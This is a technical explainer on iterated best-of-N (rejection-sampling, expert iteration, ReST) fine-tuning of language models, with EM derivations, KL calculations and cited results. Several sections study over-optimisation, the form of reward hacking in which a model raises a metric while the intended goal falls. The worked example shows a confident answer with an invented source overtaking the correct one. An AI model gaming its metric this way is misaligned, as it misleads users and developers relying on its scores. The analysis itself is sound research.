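# Iterated best-of-N training of language models and the over-optimisation of its metric

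## The training loop and the ideas behind it

Iterated best-of-N training improves a language model by fine-tuning it on the best of its own answers. The model writes several answers to each of many prompts, a metric scores each answer, and the developers fine-tune the model on the highest-scoring ones. The fine-tuned model then writes the answers for the next round. Researchers have applied the method to mathematics, programming and translation, under names that include rejection-sampling fine-tuning, expert iteration and reinforced self-training. Its main weakness is that the metric is often only a stand-in for what the developers want. If they select hard enough on such a metric, the model's scores may rise even as it gets worse at the intended task.

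### One round on one problem

Suppose a model is asked how many whole numbers from 1 to 60 are divisible by 3 but not by 4. The answer is 15, because five of the twenty multiples of 3 are also multiples of 4. The model writes eight solutions, which differ because it picks its words partly at random, and three of them end in 15. A short program compares each final number with the stored answer and discards the other five solutions. The developers then fine-tune the model on the three that remain, including their reasoning, together with the surviving solutions to the other problems in the set. This makes the model somewhat more likely to write similar solutions. In the second round, it might get five out of eight right.

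Best-of-N strictly means sampling N answers and keeping the one with the highest score, but with a pass/fail check all the correct answers tie, so the loop can keep them all. Chaudhry (2026), in *Is it RL or Data?*, did this with counting problems much like the one above, sampling 192 solutions to each of 100 problems from a small open model, Qwen3-4B-Base, and keeping the distinct correct ones. Only 595 of the 7,961 solutions kept came from the 34 problems that had been hard for the model, and five problems yielded no correct solution. A problem the model never solves adds nothing to the training set, so the model trains mostly on what it can already do some of the time.

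### Policy, fine-tuning, reward and divergence

In reinforcement learning, where a system learns from scores on its own attempts, a policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action. A language model fits this description. It writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, each with some probability given the prompt and the tokens so far, and the probability of a whole answer is the product of these:

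p(answer | prompt) = p(token 1 | prompt) × p(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × …

A three-token answer whose tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9 has probability 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.18. Sampling eight solutions means drawing eight times from the policy's distribution over answers. Getting three right suggests that each sample has about a 0.375 chance of being right, though eight draws give only a rough estimate. If that figure is exact, the chance that at least one of eight samples is right is 1 − 0.625⁸, or about 0.98. Researchers call this chance pass@k, where k is the number of samples.

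Supervised fine-tuning adjusts the model's weights to make a given text more probable. It does this by lowering the negative log-likelihood, which is minus the natural logarithm of the text's probability. For the three-token answer, that is −ln 0.18, or 1.71. If training raises the second token's probability from 0.4 to 0.8, the answer's probability doubles to 0.36 and the loss falls to 1.02. Probabilities add up to one, so other answers must lose the probability that this one gains. Fine-tuning therefore makes wrong solutions less probable even though it never processes them.

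In reinforcement learning, the score given to an answer is called its reward, and in this loop the metric supplies it. The aim is to raise the expected reward, which is the average over prompts and over the answers that the policy would generate. If the metric gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the expected reward is the probability of being right. The justification for why imitating selected answers should raise the expected reward comes from a statistical procedure called expectation-maximisation. Sampling and selecting form the E-step, and fine-tuning forms the M-step.

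The remaining tool is a measure of how far training has moved the policy away from the base model, the model as it stood before the first round. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each possible outcome, take the logarithm of the new probability divided by the old one, weight it by the new probability, and add up the results. Suppose the base model is right with probability 0.375 and the fine-tuned model with probability 0.75. Then

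KL = 0.75 × ln(0.75 / 0.375) + 0.25 × ln(0.25 / 0.625) = 0.520 − 0.229 = 0.291 nats,

where a nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms. No change at all would give 0, and a model that was always right would stand at ln(1 / 0.375), or 0.98 nats. These figures count only two outcomes, right and wrong. Over whole answers the divergence can be larger, since the model may also have switched from one correct method to another.

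Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) plot their results in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* against KL divergence from the initial policy, but a large divergence need not mean a large improvement. They point out that a policy can drift in directions that don't affect any score, and that a small, well-aimed change can greatly alter behaviour.

### Offline within a round, new samples between rounds

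Online reinforcement learning takes its samples from the current model. The model writes a few answers, the trainer scores them and adjusts the weights, and the adjusted model writes the next answers. This cycle often repeats hundreds of times. Offline reinforcement learning allows no new samples. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a tutorial, defines it as learning a policy entirely from a fixed dataset.

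Iterated best-of-N training combines offline and online learning. Within a round, the model first writes all its answers. The batch and the policy that wrote it then stay fixed during fine-tuning on the selected answers. Between rounds, the newly trained model writes a new batch. Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling*, call this "growing batch" reinforcement learning. These terms are not used consistently. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) avoids the word "batch" because some people use it for purely fixed data and others for methods that keep gathering more. Winata, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks*, list ReST among the online methods because its samples come from the policy under training, though "offline within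 a round" is more exact.

Developers accept the fixed batch mainly because it costs less. In *Beyond Human Data*, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) argue that training on a continual flow of new samples becomes too expensive as models grow to tens or hundreds of billions of parameters, and that separating data collection from training makes large models easier to handle. Gulcehre and colleagues add that people can read the batch before training and look for signs that the metric is rewarding the wrong thing.

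*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examines how sampling from an older version of a model affects its performance, by varying the number of training steps between refreshes of the sampling model. The starting model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, solved 47.4% of a standard set of 500 maths problems. Training on a single fixed batch raised this to 53.7%, refreshing every 100 steps raised it to 58.9%, and refreshing at every step gave between 58% and 59%. Refreshing therefore helped, but doing it at every step gave no measurable gain over doing it every 100 steps on this test. The training used pairs of a better and a worse answer, so the result carries over only loosely to a loop that imitates good answers alone.

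Chaudhry tested the loop on 73 of the counting problems. The base model scored 67.3% on new problems, and 66.9% after one round of selection and fine-tuning. After three rounds, each using samples from the latest model, it scored 70.1%. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an online method, refreshed its samples 300 times and reached 77.8%. GRPO also learns from failed answers, which the loop discards, so the experiment doesn't show how much of its lead came from fresher samples. The experiment covers only one small model and one artificial task, but it's evidence against the idea that a few rounds of filtering achieve most of the gain from online training.

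### Three kinds of metric

The loop works with any procedure that gives an answer a numerical score, but how far developers can trust the score depends on the procedure.

An exact check compares the answer with a known correct answer, or runs a program against tests. A plain text comparison would reject 1/2 where the reference has 0.5, so Lanchantin and colleagues used a checking tool that recognises equivalent forms. They also removed multiple-choice questions, because a model can pick the right option without producing useful reasoning.

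A fixed automatic score applies a set formula and gives a graded result. BLEU, an old example from machine translation, counts the short word sequences that a translation shares with a human reference. The formula can also use a neural network, provided the network is frozen and wasn't trained to predict what people like. *Learning Better Reasoning for Generative Recommendation with Semantic IDs* (2026) describes a system that recommends items to users based on their history. A teacher model writes several pieces of reasoning for each case, and a frozen model measures how much each piece raises the log-probability of the item the user chose. A piece that raises the item's probability from 0.02 to 0.08 scores ln 4, or about 1.39. Best-of-N selection keeps the piece with the highest score, or none if no piece raises the probability.

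A learned reward model is used for tasks that have no reference answer, such as replying to an open-ended request. It is a network trained to predict judgements, usually made by people, about which of two answers is better. Once trained, it can score any answer to any prompt. Lanchantin and colleagues used one called Athene-RM-8B to score replies to real users' requests. Gulcehre and colleagues used Metric X, which rates a translation without comparing it to a human one. A reward model covers far more tasks than an exact check can, but its scores are predictions and can be systematically wrong.

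### The metric and the true objective

The true objective is what the developers want from the model, and the metric only approximates it. On the counting problem, they want sound reasoning that carries over to new problems, but the program checks only the final answer. A solution with two mistakes that cancel out also ends in 15, so it goes into the training set. With a reward model, the gap between the metric and the true objective is usually wider, because the metric is an estimate of human judgement.

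A gap of this kind does little harm while selection is weak. For example, a call centre might start paying its staff by the number of calls they close per hour. At first they chat less and look things up faster, and customers get quicker help. Once these easy improvements run out, staff close still more calls by hanging up on people with complicated problems, so the count keeps rising while the service gets worse.

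In this later stage, called over-optimisation, the metric still rises but the true objective stalls or falls. Gao and colleagues connect it with Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Asking people to rate enough answers to trace the whole curve would have been expensive, so they used a large reward model, the gold model, in place of the true objective and trained smaller reward models on data it had labelled. As they optimised a policy against one of the smaller models, the gold model's score first rose and later fell.

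How soon over-optimisation sets in depends partly on selection pressure, which grows with N and the number of rounds. Gulcehre and colleagues saw a similar effect in translation. The reward model's scores kept rising when the translation model generated a second batch, but human raters' scores favoured stopping after the first. The researchers suspect the reward model became less reliable as the policy moved away from the initial model.

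### Where the method comes from

The oldest ancestor of iterated best-of-N training is self-training, in which a model labels new data and then learns from its own labels. Gulcehre and colleagues trace it to work by Scudder in 1965. Basic self-training uses no outside score. Dayan and Hinton (1997), in *Using Expectation-Maximization for Reinforcement Learning*, supplied theory for learning from one. They used expectation-maximisation to show conditions under which a procedure that doesn't rely on small gradient steps is sure to raise the average reward, even when it changes the parameters a lot. *Reinforcement learning by reward-weighted regression for operational space control* (2007) extended their framework to robot control. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, introduced expert iteration for the board game Hex. A slow search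 through possible moves acts as the expert, a fast neural network learns to imitate its choices, and the improved network guides the next search. The first language-model versions appeared in 2022. In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) name expert iteration as an inspiration, but their method has no tree search. Instead, the model writes out its reasoning, and the reasoning that leads to the right answer becomes training data. Their 6-billion-parameter model scored 72.5% on a test of common-sense questions, against 73.0% for a fine-tuned model some thirty times larger. ReST and the method of Singh and colleagues came a year later.

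Online methods such as GRPO have since become a standard way to train reasoning, and recent projects often use selection and fine-tuning alongside them. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026) describes a model for agents that act in the physical world, trained with a selection stage between two stages of reinforcement learning. The model from the first stage generates four solutions per question, and the developers retrain a clean copy of the pretrained model on the million or so examples that remain after filtering. *Never Stop Thinking* (2026), on language agents that operate in continuous time, reports two rounds of selection with automatic checks. One test score rose from 68.5 for the first round's balanced version to 74.5 for the second's, while the other fell from 71.0 to 68.5. With 200 test cases, the error margins overlap in both comparisons, so it's hard to say whether the second round helped.

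## Why selecting and fine-tuning is expectation-maximisation

Expectation-maximisation is the basis for arguing that the loop should raise the expected reward, even though no step calculates how that reward depends on the model's weights. Statisticians use the method to fit a model when part of the data is missing, and here the missing part is the answer.

### A variable that stands for success

Singh and colleagues derive the method by adding a yes/no variable O, for "optimality", to the prompt x and the answer y. The chance that O equals 1 depends on the answer's score r(x, y):

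p(O = 1 | x, y) ∝ f(r(x, y)),

where f never gives a negative number and never falls as the score rises. With a pass/fail check, for instance, a right answer always gives O = 1 and a wrong one never does. Training then aims to make O = 1 as probable as possible given only the prompt:

log p(O = 1 | x) = log Σ p(y | x) p(O = 1 | x, y),

where p(y | x) is the policy and the sum runs over every answer that the model could write. There are far too many answers to add up. Expectation-maximisation gets round this with a second distribution over answers, q, and a quantity L that never exceeds the target:

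L = E_q[log p(O = 1 | x, y)] − KL(q ‖ p) ≤ log p(O = 1 | x).

Here E_q means the average over answers, weighted by q. The inequality holds because the logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms (Jensen's inequality). L is high when q stays close to the policy and favours answers that are likely to succeed.

The E-step keeps the policy fixed and picks the q that makes L as large as possible, which turns out to be the policy reweighted by f:

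q(y | x) = p(y | x) f(r(x, y)) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the sum of the numerators over all answers to that prompt, so that q adds up to one. With this q, L equals the target exactly. The M-step then keeps q fixed and adjusts the model's weights. Only the term KL(q ‖ p) depends on them, and shrinking it means raising the average of log p(y | x) over answers from q. This is supervised fine-tuning, except that each answer counts in proportion to its weight in q.

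On the counting problem, each solution had a 0.375 chance of being right. The E-step sets the probability of every wrong solution to zero and multiplies that of every right one by 1/0.375, or 2.67. L is then ln 0.375, or −0.98. If fine-tuning doubles the chance of a right solution to 0.75 and leaves the mix of right solutions unchanged, L rises to ln 0.75, or −0.29.

Nobody can list q in full either, so the developers approximate it by sampling answers from the policy and weighting each one by f(r). With a pass/fail check, each weight is 0 or 1, so weighting the samples is the same as filtering them.

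### How the choice of f changes the selection

Suppose a prompt has only three possible answers. A is bad, B is good, and C is a bad answer that scores well on the metric, such as a confident reply with an invented source. The base model gives them probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and their metric scores are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9.

If f(r) = r, an exact E-step changes the probabilities of A, B and C to 0.25, 0.43 and 0.32. When the only scores are 0 and 1, the same f gives plain filtering. f can also be a threshold, equal to 1 for scores above some value and 0 otherwise. A threshold of 0.5 removes A and leaves B with 0.67 and C with 0.33, while a threshold of 0.8 leaves only C. ReST, the method of Gulcehre and colleagues, fine-tunes several times on one batch and raises the threshold each time. Keeping the best of N samples also fits the scheme, with a weight that depends on the rank of an answer's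 score.

Singh and colleagues obtain reward-weighted regression, a method from robot control, by setting f(r) = exp(r). This selects weakly among the three answers, giving them shares of 0.56, 0.26 and 0.18. *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum* (Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues, 2021) uses the same name for a different formula, which weights by the reward itself and requires every reward to be positive because a probability can't be negative. Adding a constant to all the scores can make them positive, but it weakens the selection. With 1 added to each score, B's share after one round is 0.25 instead of 0.43.

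The exponential is always positive, and a constant added to the scores cancels out. However, Štrupl and colleagues show that exponentiating rewards can change which policy is best, contrary to an earlier claim. For example, a sure score of 1 has a higher mean than an even chance of 0 or 1.8 (1 against 0.9), but the gamble has the higher mean exponential (3.52 against 2.72). A metric that gives the same answer different scores on different occasions could create such a gamble.

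### What the guarantee covers

Xu (2026), in *An Expectation-Maximization Perspective on Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, proves that an ideal round with f(r) = r never lowers the expected reward, J. The argument fits on one line:

log J(new policy) ≥ L(new policy, q) ≥ L(old policy, q) = log J(old policy).

In this version, L averages over prompts as well as answers, and it bounds log J from below. The first inequality holds because of this bound, and the second because the M-step did not lower L. The final equality holds because the E-step set q so that L equals log J.

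The proof requires an exact E-step, but a real batch only approximates it. An answer with a probability of 0.01 appears in fewer than 8% of batches of eight samples, so it will usually be missing from the training set, however high its score. Fine-tuning can also improve the fit to the sampled answers while worsening the fit to q as a whole, and then the second inequality may fail. Taking more samples per prompt reduces both problems.

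The model must also be able to move towards q. Ghosh, Machado and Le Roux (2020), in *An operator view of policy gradient methods*, prove that when f(r) = r, any policy closer to q than the old one has a higher expected reward, so the fit needn't be perfect. With another f, the guarantee applies to the expected value of f(r), and a model that can't match q may raise that value while its expected reward falls.

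Ghosh and colleagues tested this in a small grid world of four rooms, where an agent had to walk from one corner to the opposite corner. The policy used the same parameters in every location, which limited how well it could fit q. Weighting actions by a higher power of their value sped up early learning, but training then converged to a suboptimal policy. When they gradually lowered the power to 1, the agent learned quickly and also reached the best policy.

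Štrupl and colleagues prove that the rounds converge to the best possible policy, but only for a policy that can set every probability independently. A language model uses the same weights for all prompts, so its training may stall at a policy that no small change would improve.

All of these results concern the metric alone. J is the average of r, and the true objective appears nowhere in the proofs.

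### More rounds, more selection pressure

With f(r) = r, an exact round multiplies each answer's probability by its score and rescales the results to add up to one. After t rounds,

p_t(y | x) ∝ p₀(y | x) × r(x, y)^t,

where p₀ is the base model. Ghosh and colleagues derive a more general form for tasks in which an agent takes many actions in a row. For the three answers above, the formula gives:

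| Round | Share of A | Share of B | Share of C | Mean score | KL from base model (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.73 | 1.06 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.37 | 0.62 | 0.78 | 1.34 |

If B is the only answer that the developers want, B's share measures the true objective. In the first round, the shares of B and C both rise and A's falls. But the ratio of C's probability to B's is multiplied by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, in every round, and once A's share is almost zero, C's can grow only if B's shrinks. In the third round B's share falls while the mean score still rises, which is over-optimisation. After six rounds B's share would be 0.15, lower than in the base model.

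The guarantee holds throughout this example. Each E-step is exact, there is no sampling error, and the model fits q perfectly. More rounds bring the policy closer to the metric's optimum, which is to give answer C every time.

Ghosh and colleagues show that an exact round raises the mean score by the variance of the scores divided by their mean. In the first round this gain is 0.0816/0.28, or 0.29. By the third round it is only 0.05, because most of the probability lies on two answers with fairly similar scores. The good answer starts to become less likely in that round, but developers who watched only the metric would see little cause for alarm because training would seem to be levelling off.

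The number of rounds also has the same effect as the strength of a KL penalty. Suppose the developers skipped the loop and looked directly for the policy π that maximises

E_π[log r] − β KL(π ‖ p₀),

where β sets how heavily they penalise distance from the base model. The solution is proportional to p₀ × r^(1/β), so t exact rounds lead to the same policy as a penalty with β = 1/t. Going from one round to three is like cutting β from 1 to a third. Developers who add rounds therefore loosen the tie to the base model, even if their training code contains no such penalty.

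### Passing answers keep their ratio

With a pass/fail metric, r^t is 1 for every right answer and 0 for every wrong one, for any number of rounds t. The first exact round therefore removes all wrong answers, and later rounds change nothing. Real training takes several rounds because fine-tuning moves the model only part of the way to q, and because new samples can include right answers to problems that had none before.

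Since every passing answer gets the same weight, the ratio between the probabilities of any two passing answers never changes. Suppose the 0.375 chance of a right answer on the counting problem consists of 0.3 for sound solutions and 0.075 for solutions whose mistakes cancel out. After an exact round, these become 0.8 and 0.2. Flawed solutions still make up a fifth of those that pass, but the model is now much more likely to write one.

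This applies only to exact rounds. In a small batch, one kind of solution may be missing by chance, and the fine-tuned model will then favour the other. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2025) treats the preserved ratios as an advantage. It uses the base model with its wrong answers filtered out as an explicit target, and argues that ordinary reinforcement learning concentrates on the most probable parts of such a target and neglects the rest. The paper's method lets the developer choose how much precision to give up for variety. On a benchmark of theorem proving in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, the method beat all earlier ones on coverage.

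### Why easy prompts get more weight

The E-step divides by Z(x), so the weights for each prompt add up to one and a hard prompt counts as much as an easy one. The usual implementation skips this division and pools the correct samples from all prompts with equal weight. With 32 samples per prompt, a prompt that the model solves with probability 0.9 contributes about 29 solutions, and one with probability 0.1 contributes about 3. The easy prompt therefore has nine times as much influence on the fine-tuning, although the model has far less left to learn from it. Singh and colleagues include the division in their derivation of q but omit it from their training loss.

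The shortcut is still expectation-maximisation, but with a different goal. Xu treats the prompt and the answer as a single object and normalises over all prompts together, which produces exactly these unequal weights. The goal is then to raise the average solve rate. Dividing prompt by prompt raises the average logarithm of the solve rate instead, as Davis and Recht (2025) show in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*. If s is the solve rate on one prompt, then

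gradient of log s = (1/s) × gradient of s,

so a prompt with a solve rate of 0.1 gets a weight of 10, and one with a solve rate of 0.9 gets a weight of 1.1. An idealised version of GRPO raises twice the arcsine of the square root of s, which gives a weight of 1/√(s(1 − s)). That is 3.3 at a solve rate of 0.1 and also at 0.9, but only 2 at 0.5, so GRPO favours both very hard and very easy prompts over those in the middle.

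In practice, the choice comes down to dividing each prompt's contribution by the number of samples, N, or by the number of correct ones, K. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) works out what dividing by K achieves when N is limited. The resulting goal is a weighted sum of pass@1, pass@2 and so on up to pass@N, with weights of 1, 1/2, … 1/N, and it approaches the logarithm as N grows. For one prompt the weight on the gradient of s is

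(1 − (1 − s)^N) / s.

With 32 samples and a solve rate of 0.01, this comes to about 27 rather than 100, because there is a 72% chance that all 32 samples fail and the prompt contributes nothing. *RL2ML* (2026) builds on this exact match between a limited number of samples and the objective that they optimise. Davis and Recht also describe a way to optimise the logarithm itself, by sampling each prompt until it yields a set number of correct answers. At a solve rate of 0.01, that takes about 100 samples per correct answer.

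Researchers disagree about whether the logarithm of the solve rate is a better goal than the solve rate itself. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer it. A model that could solve every prompt would do so under either goal, so the choice matters only for the course of training and for models that can't solve every prompt. Davis and Recht also doubt that using the logarithm is maximum likelihood in the usual sense when a prompt has several correct answers.

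*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* argues that the logarithm is the natural goal for tasks with a right answer, and reports that its method matched or beat GRPO in every setting tested. On maths problems, the method used test-time samples up to 20 times more efficiently. These experiments used online training, so they only indirectly support dividing by K in a loop with a few large batches.

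### The first step is a policy gradient

Online methods usually raise the expected reward by following its gradient. REINFORCE, the basic method of this kind, samples answers from the current policy and moves the weights in the direction

E[r × gradient of log p(y | x)].

At the start of an M-step, the policy being trained is still the one that generated the batch, so without the per-prompt division, the gradient of the reward-weighted loss is exactly the REINFORCE gradient. Ghosh and colleagues therefore describe REINFORCE as a single gradient step of a procedure that would otherwise fit q completely.

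The two methods differ from the second step onwards, because the samples still come from the old policy. To keep following the gradient of the expected reward on these samples, a trainer has to multiply each term by an importance weight, the answer's new probability divided by its old one. Xu points out that the M-step omits this weight. The weight can become extreme for long answers. If training raises the probability of each token in a 400-token answer by 1%, the weight is 1.01^400, or about 54. GRPO and an older online method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), limit such weights by clipping them, which introduces errors of its own.

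Leaving out the weights also changes where training ends. With the three answers, following the true gradient for long enough would put all the probability on C. An M-step stops at probabilities of 0.25, 0.43 and 0.32, however long it runs, and only a new batch can change the policy further. The fixed batch therefore limits how much over-optimisation one round can cause.

### Recent methods that start from this view

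Xu turns the derivation into a training method called EM Policy Gradient. The model writes several solutions to each problem, trains on them without importance weights or clipping, and then writes new ones. Unlike the filtering loop, this method keeps the failed solutions. It rescales the scores within each small batch and subtracts their mean, so a poor solution gets a negative weight and training makes it less probable. The method's guarantee assumes positive rewards, so it doesn't apply here.

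Xu compared the method with GRPO on four Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. The tests were GSM8K, which contains school-level word problems, and a harder set from mathematics competitions. The general 7-billion-parameter model scored 0.888 on GSM8K and 0.742 on the harder set, against 0.867 and 0.730 with GRPO. With the largest model, the method did slightly better than GRPO on GSM8K and slightly worse on the harder set. It also often produced shorter solutions. On GSM8K, the smallest model's solutions settled at 120 to 180 tokens, against 200 to 500 with GRPO.

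On GSM8K, the 7-billion-parameter model specialised for maths scored 0.918 with Xu's method and 0.004 with GRPO. Both methods used the same settings, so GRPO's collapse may only mean that the settings didn't suit it. The other differences are mostly a point or two. The scores are averages over the last ten checkpoints, so they don't show how much results would vary between runs. The results suggest that training can work without importance weights on these tasks, but they are weak evidence that it works better without them.

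*Learning to Reason in LLMs by Expectation Maximization* (Lee, Kveton and colleagues, 2026) treats only the reasoning as missing data, since the training set supplies the correct answer. An exact E-step would sample reasoning from the policy's distribution given both the question and that answer. This is infeasible for a language model, so the paper compares three approximations, all of which discard any sample with a wrong final answer. Rejection sampling gives the model only the question. Prompt posterior sampling adds the correct answer to the prompt as a hint. STaR, from Zelikman and colleagues, gives the hint only after a first attempt has failed.

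The task was to predict the scores that people had given to chatbot replies and summaries on nine measures of quality. Lee and colleagues trained five models of up to 8 billion parameters for five rounds on 2,000 examples, and repeated each experiment three times. On the correctness of chatbot replies, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct predicted 28.4% of the scores exactly before training. Its best result after training was 26.6% with rejection sampling, 40.5% with STaR and 43.9% with the hint always given. Always giving the hint came first in 37 of the 45 combinations of model and measure, and tied in one. Rejection sampling still did worse than always giving the hint when it was allowed up to five attempts per question.

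These figures use each method's best test-set accuracy from any round, which makes all three methods look somewhat better than they would in practice. The ranking is consistent enough to show that the sampling method matters a great deal on this task, but the ranking may not hold on others. Lee and colleagues chose tasks in which knowing the answer makes the reasoning much easier to write, and they expect little benefit in complex mathematics. A hint also changes the distribution the model samples from, and filtering by the final answer doesn't correct for this. In preliminary experiments on problem-solving, Singh and colleagues found that hints led to many more solutions with the right answer but faulty reasoning.

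## How strongly best-of-N selects

Best-of-N selection depends only on the order of the scores, so doubling every score, for example, doesn't change which output is selected. We can therefore use N to calculate how strongly one round selects, without knowing the task or the metric.

### The distribution of the winning answer

Let F(y) be the share of the policy's samples that score lower than answer y, and suppose for now that no two samples ever tie. A sample y wins its batch if the other N − 1 samples all score lower, which has probability F(y)^(N−1), and any of the N samples could be the winner. The winning answer therefore has the distribution

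p_N(y) = p(y) × N × F(y)^(N−1),

where p is the policy that wrote the batch. This is an E-step whose weights depend on rank. With N = 16, the best answers become up to 16 times more likely, while an answer at the median keeps only 1/2,048 of its probability. The break-even point lies at F = 0.83, so only the top 17% of answers gain.

Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, give two measures of selection pressure for this distribution. One is the win rate, the chance that the winner scores higher than a fresh sample from the same policy. It loses only if the fresh sample is the best of all N + 1, so the win rate is N/(N + 1). This is also the winner's mean quantile, the average of F. The other measure is the KL divergence from the sampling policy, which is the average of ln(N × F^(N−1)) over winners. Since ln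 F averages −1/N among winners,

KL = ln N − (N − 1)/N.

| N | Mean quantile of the winner | Share of answers that gain probability | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.80 | 37% | 0.64 |
| 16 | 0.94 | 17% | 1.84 |
| 64 | 0.98 | 6% | 3.17 |

Going from 16 to 64 samples per prompt raises the mean quantile by only 0.04, but it increases the KL divergence by more than a nat.

### When the KL formula overstates the distance

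This KL formula is only an upper bound, as Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, though researchers treated it as exact for years. Their simplest example is a model with two equally likely answers, one better than the other. For any N, best-of-N can at most return the better answer every time, so its KL divergence from the base model never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats. The formula gives 3.17 nats for N = 64.

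The formula is accurate when the same answer is unlikely to turn up twice in a batch. If no answer has a probability above δ, this requires N²δ to be far below 1. With N = 64, every answer must have a probability well under 1 in 4,000. Most long replies easily meet this condition, but short factual ones don't. When Beirami and colleagues tested a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model on prompts such as "What is the capital of France?", the formula's value was already far too high at about 20 samples.

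Ties have a similar effect. On the counting problem, where each solution had a 0.375 chance of being right, best-of-8 with random tie-breaking returns a right solution 98% of the time. The resulting distribution is 0.86 nats from the base model, compared with 1.20 by the formula, and no value of N can raise this distance above 0.98 nats.

Beirami and colleagues also offer a way to estimate the real distance from the probability ε that the sampling policy gave to the selected answer. The average of

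ln[(1 − (1 − ε)^N) / ε]

is never below the true KL divergence. If the selected answers typically have a probability of 0.2, this gives about 1.6 nats at N = 64, roughly half of what the formula gives. For very unlikely answers this estimate is almost one nat too high, and a refined version corrects for that. Published best-of-N curves that rely on the formula, including those of Gao and colleagues, therefore show the policy as having moved at least as far as it really did.

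Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, derives the same upper bound differently, using the fact that the selection acts on ranks and that translating a rank into an answer cannot increase the KL divergence. Verdun, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment*, review further work showing that the reward gain can grow no faster than the square root of the KL divergence.

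### How rounds compound

If fine-tuning reproduces the winners' distribution exactly, each sample from the new model is equivalent to the winner of an earlier batch of 16. The best of 16 such samples in the next round is therefore equivalent to the best of 256 from the original model. In the formula, the share of samples scoring below y falls from F to F^N after the first round, so the second round brings the total weight to N² × F^(N²−1). Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024) point out in *BOND* that t rounds of best-of-N equal a single best-of-N^t.

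| Rounds of best-of-16 | Samples drawn per prompt | Equivalent N | Mean quantile | KL from base model (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 16 | 0.94 | 1.84 |
| 2 | 32 | 256 | 0.996 | 4.55 |
| 3 | 48 | 4,096 | 0.9998 | 7.32 |
| 4 | 64 | 65,536 | 0.99998 | 10.09 |

Four rounds of best-of-16 need only 64 samples per prompt, yet they select as hard as one round with 65,536. Going from one round to four raises the KL divergence from 1.84 to 10.09 nats, but the limit on the reward gain grows with the square root of the divergence, so it rises by a factor of only 2.3.

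Weighting answers by their scores selects less strongly as the remaining scores converge. Best-of-N ranks each batch afresh, so a difference of 0.001 between the two best answers counts as much as a difference of 1. Each round after the first therefore adds nearly ln 16, or 2.77 nats, of selection, even if the remaining differences in score are mostly noise.

Sessa and colleagues tested compounding on a model that summarises news articles. They trained it to match best-of-2 or best-of-4, and replaced the sampling model with the latest version every 1,000 steps. The scores kept rising, while those of models trained to match a fixed best-of-4, best-of-8 or best-of-16 levelled off. At equal KL divergence, the repeated and fixed versions did about equally well. In this experiment, repetition achieved the effect of a large N with less compute, but with the same drift.

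Real loops usually select less strongly than best-of-N^t. Fine-tuning may move the model only part of the way to the best-of-N distribution. If each round of best-of-16 moved the model only as far as an exact best-of-4 would, four rounds would equal best-of-256 and end 4.55 nats from the starting model. Ties also slow the compounding, and with a pass/fail metric they stop it once every answer passes. The N^t rule also describes each prompt separately. A loop that collects one winner for each of only a few thousand prompts may teach the model those particular answers, and the selection would then have less effect on new prompts.

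Some developers restart each round's fine-tuning from the original weights, as was done for Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0. This does not by itself undo the compounding, because the latest model still writes the samples. After three exact rounds of best-of-16, the fourth training set follows the best-of-65,536 distribution. A restarted model that fits this set perfectly ends up with the same output distribution as the latest model would have if trained on it. Restarting helps only to the extent that the fit is imperfect, since the restarted model has to change more and may stop short of the target. It also removes any drift from earlier rounds that the selected answers don't carry. Developers could keep the selection at best-of-16 only by sampling from the base model every round, but then further rounds would make no progress.

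### Other rules for choosing answers

A loop can also keep the best few answers, every answer above a threshold, or every answer that passes a check. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, analyse picking at random from the top N/M of N samples. M sets the selection pressure, and drawing more samples only makes the cut-off more precise. Beirami and colleagues analyse sampling until an answer clears a set score.

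| Rule | KL from sampling policy | Win rate | If every answer is bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top one of N | at most ln N − (N − 1)/N | at most N/(N + 1) | keeps the least bad |
| Random pick from the top N/M | about ln M for large N | about 1 − 1/(2M) | keeps one of the least bad |
| Above a threshold that a share w of samples clears | ln(1/w) | 1 − w/2 | keeps none |
| Every passing answer, with pass rate s | ln(1/s) | 1 − s/2, with ties as half a win | keeps none |

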